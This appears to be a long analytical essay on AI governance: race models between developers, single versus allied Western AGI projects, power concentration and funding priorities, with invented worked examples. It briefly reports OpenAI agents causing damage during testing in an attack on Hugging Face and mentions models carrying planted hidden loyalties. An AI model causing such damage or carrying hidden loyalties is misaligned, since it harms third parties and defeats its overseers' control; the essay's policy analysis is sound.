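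Whether companies could restrain themselves without a rule or a merger depends partly on how dangerous they think the race is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms and a level of safety knowledge that advances at a speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the firms start level with safety, keeping pace with it is at least as profitable for both as racing forever when

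λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the effective rate of disaster if they race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety advances at 40% of top speed. Restraint then pays once the disaster rate reaches 6% a year.

Each firm might still prefer to race while the other holds back. Racing is therefore the stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint when it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A public agreement could be enough to get both firms to hold back in that middle range, without a merger. However, the model assumes that both firms agree on how large the risk is, and the heads of real AI companies don't.

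Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high and firms can't monitor each other well, each waits for the other to stop first. These findings are the opposite of the 2013 result, in which teams knowing more about each other makes things worse. The newer findings are probably the better guide, because frontier developers respond to each other every few months, while the teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't respond. The newer findings support early disclosure of internal models.

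*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives less reason to expect restraint. In its model, if a catastrophe would hit both players no matter who caused it, neither can avoid it by letting the other win, so the risk doesn't affect the decision to race. The model has two identical players, which fits the United States and China better than it fits a market with eight developers near the frontier.

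### A single Western project

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson, who also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider whether the United States and its allies should merge their work on AGI. Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they call this very uncertain.

They accept that a merger would reduce racing within the West, but possibly not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain companies that stay separate. Competition can also improve safety when companies inspect one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible. Altman, for example, recently made a quick promise to match Anthropic's outside evaluators, though neither company's promise has yet been tested in a close race.

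Merging US developers into one project could make the race with China either safer or more dangerous. Pooling their chips might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own developers in response, and bureaucracy could cancel out the gain from pooling. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the goal of beating China, arguing that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage and that cooperation carries much less risk of catastrophe.

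The effect on security is similarly unclear. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the government's best protection, but it is also a more valuable target, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier. A very large project could also have more people and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. Without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct or find a hidden loyalty in a model. The project would have less reason to sell its best AI, and it would probably work more closely with the president than several companies could. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that written limits on its power would still constrain the project once it became very powerful, because its survival wouldn't depend on obeying them.

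When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If only one project existed, the government would have to either accept a refusal or force the project to comply, and force seems more likely.

How people weigh these risks depends heavily on how likely they think an accident is. Suppose a merger would cut the risk of an accidental catastrophe by two-fifths but raise the risk of a permanent seizure of power from 3% to 10%. Assume too that the two outcomes are equally bad and that nobody can seize power after a catastrophe. If the accident risk starts at 50%, the merger lowers the combined risk from about 52% to 37%. If it starts at 10%, the merger raises the combined risk from about 13% to 15%. The break-even point is an accident risk of about 16%.

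These numbers are invented, but real estimates vary just as widely. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, while Gan starts from 75%. Two people who agreed completely about the effects of a merger could therefore disagree about whether it should happen.

### Sharing control with allies

An allied project is meant to keep the benefits of a merger without giving one country all the power. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Google and OpenAI. The US government would lead this project, unlike the multinational developer, which would not include the United States. The proposal is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and got different levels of access.

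The partnership would start with one computing cluster and one frontier training run as a pilot. If that went well, members would pay for larger runs and then bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chip makers could then sell their best chips mainly or only to the partnership. The partnership would have a near-monopoly on frontier AI in the West, enforced through the chip supply.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and some depend on how much power the allies would really have.

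He expects Washington to make most decisions after consulting its allies, and the clusters to be in the United States under American security. Allies could object or leave, and their threat to leave would be strongest early on, when the project still needed Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese chips. Once the chips were running in American data centres, their departure would hurt the project much less. The check on abuse might therefore be weakest just when the AI became powerful.

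Part of the financial case has also weakened. Belfield thought the cost of frontier training could soon exceed what companies would risk. But judging by their spending plans for 2026, the largest American technology companies can still pay for it without help from allied governments.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes more specific powers for the allies. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so the United States would need support from at least five other founders.

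Physical safeguards would back up the voting rules. Only half the data centres would be in the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut them down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically feasible. Splitting the weights should make it harder to take a stored copy, but a running model needs usable weights, so whoever controlled the building might still be able to seize them.

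The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. The Forethought proposal accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in exchange for a longer lead and more freedom to pause. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if the members do pause, because otherwise the project would increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

### Comparing the options

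| | Several companies | One national project | An allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | High without a common rule | Low at home, but China may speed up | Low among members, but China may speed up |
| Security | Uneven, unless governments set strict standards | Probably the strongest | Strong, but more countries have access |
| Accountability | Rivals, courts and customers can resist | Depends mostly on one government | Allies can object, and can block some decisions if the treaty lets them |
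| Reversibility | Governments can still merge them later | Very hard to undo after a long lead | Easy to undo as a pilot, much harder after a full merger |

Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, the one meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Stopping a leading state would require intrusive vetting, limits on foreign staff and work in sealed rooms. Many researchers would hate these measures, and a company that adopted them alone could lose those researchers to a competitor. A government could avoid that problem by imposing the same standards on every developer, without merging them.

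Companies that agree to slow down might also break competition law. Under American guidance, regulators judge joint standard-setting case by case, and Gan thinks they could treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. Smaller developers would have good reason to be suspicious of joint standards or research limits written by the largest companies.

A merger of frontier AI developers would be hard to reverse, which is a strong reason not to merge them yet. A government can combine several companies later, but splitting up a single project with a long lead would require the people in charge to give up power. Waiting is also risky, because a fast takeoff might leave no time to set up a working project. A pilot project among allied countries could prepare for that case while the companies continued to operate separately.

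Some designs fall between one project and many. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a single project that does only the first, most expensive stage of training and safety testing and must then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. They also suggest keeping several developers but requiring a central body to approve the training of much more capable models. They think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the choice between them.

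They also propose a limit on how far a leader can pull ahead. The leader would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. At the tenfold annual growth that Korinek reported, those models would be about a year behind, so the rule would change little while rivals are already only months behind. In a takeoff ten times as fast, they would be about five weeks behind. The rule could then keep competitors in the race, but each of them would have to secure a very powerful model.

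## How concentrated control changes research and funding priorities

A priority ranking orders problems or projects by the expected value of further work on them. If a few people control frontier AI, work aimed at influencing them ranks higher, because persuading one of them can change a lot at once. Work to limit their power also ranks higher, because that power is dangerous in itself.

These two kinds of work can conflict. A researcher who wants OpenAI to test its models more carefully may do best by helping the company, perhaps by drafting its safety policies or working there. A researcher who fears that OpenAI will become too powerful would rather help its competitors, regulators and whistleblowers.

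Persuading one developer also achieves less when others can take its place, as they did after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. If there were only one frontier developer, its refusal would matter far more, and so would the question of who gave a private company that much say.

### Advising the people in charge

Much of the field's early work went into preparing advice for a few decision-makers. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University. In *AI Governance* (2018), Dafoe asks readers to imagine that a year from now a leading laboratory sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months in strategic fields, which might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis and AI research. Nobody would know which ability would come first or how hard it would be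 to make the systems safe.

Dafoe defines the problem of AI governance as preparing for this scenario and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI. He asks what advice researchers can give to laboratories, governments, campaigners and the public, now and at key moments later. He says the field aims to raise the odds that the people building and using advanced AI have the right goals and incentives, and enough time and support to act on them.

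The agenda has three parts, which Dafoe compares to planning a city. Research on the technical landscape is like studying the price and strength of steel. Research on politics is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might end up harming one another. Research on ideal governance is like drawing up the master plan. Dafoe discusses concentration mostly under politics. He thought a few firms might capture most of the value from AI services, because a company with more customers collects more data and can build a better product. Countries without an AI industry already feared missing out on the most rewarding work.

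He deliberately didn't rank his research questions, but told researchers to choose ones that are important, tractable and neglected, and gave a rough test for each. A question is more likely to be important if its answer would inform an urgent policy decision, and more likely to be tractable if someone can study it in isolation. It is more likely to be neglected if the answer wouldn't add to anyone's profit or power. By this last test, research on how to limit developers' power should be especially neglected, since developers have little reason to pay for it.

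Dafoe also saw the danger of concentrated power. His list of four catastrophic risks starts with "robust totalitarianism", in which surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons shift power from the public to leaders. But another passage of his agenda favours more concentration. If a race is likely, and close races are the most dangerous, Dafoe thought it would arguably be better for those ahead to stop their capabilities from spreading. That is good advice only if they use the extra time to be careful.

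### A promise, some policies and a request

GovAI also worked on a way to share the gains if one company won. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits from transformative AI. In a 2019 talk of the same name, O'Keefe traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that advanced AI should serve all of humanity.

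As an invented example, suppose the clause took a fifth of any annual profit above 1% of world output. World output is about $110 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.1 trillion, and a company with a profit of $2.1 trillion would have to give away $200 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of less than $1 billion in its best reported quarter of 2026, so signing would cost it nothing for now. The reason to ask early is that a company that doesn't know whether it will win may accept terms it would reject after winning.

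The clause is an example of work whose value depends on how concentrated AI development is. If there are only a few developers, a handful of signatures would cover most of the possible windfall. Competition among many developers would push prices down, so customers would get most of the benefit through cheap AI and the clause might never apply.

Enforcement would be hard because a company with profits that large could probably renegotiate almost anything. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, a cap on investors' returns, but its 2025 recapitalisation removed the cap long before the company had profits near that size.

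Funders were meanwhile looking for government policies worth supporting. Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that later became Coefficient Giving. Around 2021 he wrote that it was hard to identify policy goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023) offered some, which he stressed were his own and might change. He thinks the United States generally regulates too much, but he made an exception for AI because half the experts saw a reasonable chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

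Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) reproduces one writer's proposals, the first of which is to control exports of frontier models. Officials could identify those models by their abilities or by a training compute threshold, for instance the amount $1 billion could buy in 2023. The proposal also includes some limits on API access to make distillation harder. The second proposal is to require security features on the most advanced chips.

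Both ideas depend on having few developers and chip makers to regulate. The government has since tried something close to the first idea with its June 2026 directive, which took Claude Fable 5 off the market.

In a 2023 essay, *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked AI companies to fund safety research and security, support safety standards and avoid hype. He also asked them to settle their governance and their investors' expectations in advance, so that they could later give up profit to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are both formally meant to serve that purpose. But arrangements made in advance have not always held. OpenAI's board could not enforce its 2023 decision to fire Sam Altman, and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

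### What specialists told funders

Open Philanthropy also paid for a survey to help with such choices. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* covers goals that are more specific than "reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe" but broader than a single project. Getting developers to accept outside audits would be one such goal, while paying an auditor to examine one model would be a project. The researchers sent the survey to 229 people they believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, according to Rethink Priorities' *Publications* list.

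The sample was suitable for finding out what this field wanted, but it was unlikely to include people who reject longtermism or who think developers get too much attention. Rethink Priorities shared the full report only on request and expected readers to follow a policy on sharing information. Funders could use the ratings, but it was harder for outsiders to check how much the respondents disagreed.

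The GovAI survey *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., May 2023) collected the views of 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society. It reports overwhelming support for risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, limits on how customers use models, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

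Such broad agreement is useful to a regulator writing minimum standards, but not to a funder with money for only one project, because the survey covered what laboratories should do, not what to fund first. Its focus on laboratories also rested on the assumption that they were the right actors to influence. Rethink Priorities later commissioned a wider review, *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, which includes plans for protecting animals after transformative AI arrives. A funder who cares about animals could rank that work highly regardless of how many companies control frontier AI.

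### When power is the problem

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, has gone further than most in treating concentrated power as a separate priority. It has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but at first it worried mainly about AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (June 2025) announced that the organisation had added AI-enabled power grabs near the top. The new entry replaced "stable totalitarianism", previously listed as an emerging problem, because a small group could gain a dangerous amount of control without creating anything that looked like traditional totalitarianism.

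80,000 Hours was unsure how likely or severe such power grabs were, but thought they might deserve attention even more than a takeover by AI itself, because so few people worked on them. It also accepted that the problem might look smaller after more study, or that solving the other problems on its list might mostly solve this one.

By July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed its core problems in this order:

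1. power-seeking AI systems
2. extreme power concentration
3. engineered pandemics
4. great power conflict
5. factory farming
6. global health
7. climate change.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives the argument for the second entry. Its author, Rose Hadshar, also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* and Forethought's paper on a single Western project. She argues that leaders of large undertakings have always had to persuade a lot of people to go along with them. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. With AI workers, leaders would no longer need that cooperation, and income would shift from employees to the owners of capital. If AI research were also automated, one developer might pull far ahead.

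Hadshar describes three ways this economic power could become political power. A small group could seize an institution such as an army, become rich enough to bypass institutions, or interfere with other people's ability to understand what is happening. Each makes the others easier. For example, a company that controls the AI advisers people rely on could use them to make a merger that increases its wealth look harmless.

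Wealth could matter even if elections continued. Like Dean Ball, Hadshar worries that governments would have less reason to look after their citizens once most of their revenue came from AI companies.

A more extreme possibility is that one company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hadshar thinks it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and keep its technology from leaking. Walmart has the highest revenue of any company in her comparison, equal to about 0.6% of world output. A company would therefore have to grow enormously just to reach that starting point, and bypassing a single government seems much more plausible.

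Neglectedness is a large part of the case for ranking the problem so high. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk, and even fewer full time. By comparison, its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on aligning and controlling AI. No one knows how much those few dozen can achieve, because hardly anyone has tried. But most people with power would also lose if one small group took over, so they have a reason to help prevent it.

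Hadshar's advice to readers is more cautious than the ranking suggests. She thinks most people should keep the risk in mind but not work on it directly for now, because there are few jobs and clumsy efforts could do harm by giving ambitious people ideas or starting a scramble for power. For people well placed to help, she suggests training AI to follow the law, auditing models for hidden loyalties, improving security inside laboratories and protecting whistleblowers. Her list leaves out a ban on superintelligent AI. If governments could enforce a ban everywhere, it would stop anyone from gaining the advantage such AI would give.

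She also considers the argument that concentration could make the world safer by ending the race and letting fewer people control AI that can design weapons. But the struggle to become the sole developer could be more dangerous than today's competition. 80,000 Hours finds it unclear whether concentration would reduce or increase the other risks overall.

### Where the money has gone

Public funding for work on AI-enabled power concentration has not matched the problem's place on the list. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on it, worth $4 million, though more money was available privately. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy had offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research. Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments.

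The political fund had at least 25 times as much to spend as the one public funding round had for limiting the power of those who control AI. These sums pay for different things, however, and the figures all date from 2025. A few large donors could quickly change the comparison.

The 80,000 Hours ranking matters to donors as well as job seekers, but it is not an independent check on what funders believe, because 80,000 Hours draws on research and advice from Coefficient Giving and Forethought, among others. If they are wrong about how AI will develop, 80,000 Hours is likely to be wrong in the same way. It also says that the exact order of its ranking is probably wrong somewhere.

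The result depends less on longtermism than it might seem. 80,000 Hours says that if it ignored future generations and animals but still expected AGI as early as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly remain its top priorities, because they threaten people alive today. If it also dropped its expectations about AI and its focus on catastrophes, global health might come first. People who disagree about longtermism can therefore support the same AI grants, and longtermists may disagree about those grants if their forecasts differ.

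### A worked example

A funder has money for only one of two grants. The first pays for work with leading developers, such as writing better safety policies. The second pays for resilience, such as helping hospitals and power companies withstand accidents and attacks, no matter whose AI causes them. The payoffs in this table are invented.

| Grant | Payoff if control is concentrated | Payoff if control is diffuse |
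|---|---|---|
| Developer-focused work | 3 | 0.5 |
| Resilience work | 1 | 2 |

If *p* is the probability that control is concentrated, the expected payoffs are

developer-focused work = 3p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 2.5p

resilience work = p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

At a probability of 46%, developer-focused work scores 1.65 and resilience scores 1.54. The two are equal at 1.5/3.5, or about 43%, and below that resilience scores higher. A drop of three or four percentage points in the forecast would therefore reverse the order.

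In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 46% of respondents leaned towards concentration. This share is not itself a probability, but if both camps were equally confident, the average probability they gave to concentration would lie between 46% and 50%. The bigger weakness is that few respondents were AI experts.

So far the example assumes that both kinds of work are equally neglected and that neither can do harm. The next table relaxes both assumptions but keeps the probability at 46%.

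| Assumption | Developer-focused score | Resilience score | Probability at which they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 1.65 | 1.54 | 43% |
| Developer-focused work has 50% more people | 1.10 | 1.54 | 63% |
| Developer-focused work may strengthen the developer | 1.28 | 1.54 | 56% |
| Both of these | 0.73 | 1.54 | 89% |

The second row is based on the assumption that an extra person's payoff is inversely proportional to the number of people already working in an area, so having 50% more people divides the payoff by 1.5. If resilience had 50% more people instead, its score would fall to 1.03, and developer-focused work would rank first at any probability above 26%.

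The third row adds the risk that helping a developer makes it dangerously powerful. If control is concentrated, there is a 20% chance of this happening, with a loss of 4, which lowers the payoff from 3 to 2.2. A 6% chance of the same loss would make the two grants equal, and any higher chance would change their order.

This kind of harm is easy to cause by accident. Hadshar notes that stronger government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. Better security slows the spread of AI, which helps whoever is ahead, but it also makes it harder for an insider to plant a hidden loyalty in a model. 80,000 Hours expects better security to reduce concentration of power on balance. Before funding work on oversight or security, a funder should ask who would gain power if it succeeded.

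Better forecasts would be valuable as well. A funder who could find out in advance which world was coming would choose developer-focused work in one case and resilience in the other, for an expected payoff of

3 × 0.46 + 2 × 0.54 = 2.46.

With the original payoffs, that is 0.81 more than the better grant is worth today. Research could not establish for certain whether control will narrow or spread, so forecasting could be worth at most 0.81 here. That maximum is still about half the value of the better grant, which is a reasonable argument for studying the question.

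Another response to uncertainty is to look for work that helps in both worlds. A grant worth 1.8 either way would beat both of the original options, although it would never be the best choice in hindsight. Recent policy proposals take this approach. After employees of AI companies called on governments to pace frontier development, Fist, Khan and colleagues published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a list of measures that people would be glad to have adopted under a wide range of forecasts.

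Others doubt that there are many of these. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh finds that some proposals look excellent until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario, and he is confident about only two for the near term. Audits for hidden loyalties are a plausible candidate because they could expose tampering by a person or an AI system. But auditors can only carry them out if the developer or the law gives them access to the model.

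### Is the focus on a few actors a mistake?

Some critics think this focus on developers exaggerates how much they decide. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies. They expect its economic effects to take decades, because businesses have to find uses for new methods, make them reliable and reorganise work around them. On this view, hospitals, banks, schools and their regulators make many of the important decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than limit who can have powerful AI, partly because such limits would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

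Someone who accepted their view would use a much lower probability of concentrated control. At 20%, developer-focused work in the original example scores 1.0 and resilience 1.8. Choosing the wrong forecast would do more harm than almost any mistake in choosing between developers.

The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that developers still deserve some special attention. OpenAI's agents caused damage during testing, before any customer had adopted them, so slow adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ordinary security measures would have limited the damage. But the most direct remedy was better isolation at OpenAI, which only OpenAI could provide.

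The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether leading in innovation brings lasting power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained most by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. Germany led much of the chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but in his account the United States did better overall because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used new machinery in many industries. A funder persuaded by this would care less about who has the best model and more about technical education and small firms.

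Ding's cases unfolded over decades and involved technologies that people had to learn to use. If a developer automated its own research, it could gain a large lead without waiting for the rest of the economy. His argument is strongest if progress stays near its present speed, and funders would learn much less from it about the first months of a fast takeoff.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. As AI replaces those contributions, institutions could drift away from human interests even if nobody stages a coup and every developer behaves responsibly. Each company would replace staff to keep up with competitors, so persuading one chief executive to stop would only make that company lose business.

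Dafoe's agenda already contained a version of this worry. The last of its four risks is that competition erodes what people value, because each actor repeatedly has to choose between its real aims and keeping up with competitors. 80,000 Hours includes gradual disempowerment among its emerging problems, below its core list.

Control by a few companies might make the drift easier to stop, since five chief executives can reach an agreement more easily than five thousand. But they would have to want an agreement, and it wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power. Work on this problem therefore has to include taxes, voting and ownership as well as developers' safety policies.

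Other critics object that the field pays too little attention to workers and to poorer countries. In 2023 TIME reported that an OpenAI contractor had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text to help make ChatGPT safer. The workers helped build the product but couldn't decide what OpenAI did, so no list of key actors would include them. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac argue that AI can repeat colonial patterns, in which some countries supply labour and data while others make the rules and keep most of the gains.

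The field has paid some attention to workers. Dafoe's agenda has a section on inequality and lost jobs, and Dafoe expects AI to increase inequality within countries and probably between them. But he considers questions of domestic politics generally less relevant if AGI arrives within ten years. Expecting fast progress can therefore lead researchers to give workers lower priority, even when they care about them.

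Researchers who focus on key actors can answer that choosing whom to persuade is separate from choosing whom to help. Even a campaign to protect Kenyan workers might start with OpenAI's managers. The distinction is sound, but people who spend most of their time with powerful actors may come to see the problem as those actors do and miss harms that only the workers could tell them about.

Workers can also have more power than you would expect from a list of key actors. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, without persuading any AI developer. If Hadshar is right, this kind of power will shrink as AI takes over more work, so there is a case for supporting it while strikes still hurt employers.

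### Researchers' ties to developers

The people who rank these problems often know the people they hope to influence. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who later worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He also thanks Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Maas, whose list of key actors came five years later. Dafoe later worked at DeepMind. The title page of the Windfall Clause report gives an OpenAI address for its lead author, O'Keefe.

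Funding connects many of the same people. *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe, 2018) lists Open Philanthropy among GovAI's funders. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of that arrangement. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined Anthropic himself in 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety, were early investors in Anthropic.

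Tallinn has defended investing in AI companies and spending the returns on safety. He argues that prominent founders would easily have found the money elsewhere, and that a richer donor can give more. Both points are reasonable, but his approach ties some of the money for checking developers to how well those developers do. A researcher who hopes for a grant or a job may hesitate to recommend measures that would seriously hurt a developer, such as breaking it up or stopping a training run.

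The ties also have advantages. Someone who has worked at a laboratory knows which safeguards are practical, and managers may listen to a person they trust. The ties have not prevented criticism of developers, either. Hadshar's scenario of a fictional company quietly taking over the American government appears on a site that Coefficient Giving advises. Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, argues that a leading developer could overpower a state.

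The effect of these connections on the field's conclusions is hard to measure, but even a small one could change which work ranks first. In the worked example, developer-focused work ranks first with an estimated payoff of 3, but resilience would rank first if that payoff were 2.7. Funders can reduce the risk of such a mistake by asking people without ties to developers to estimate the payoffs separately, and by including some who think developers deserve less attention.
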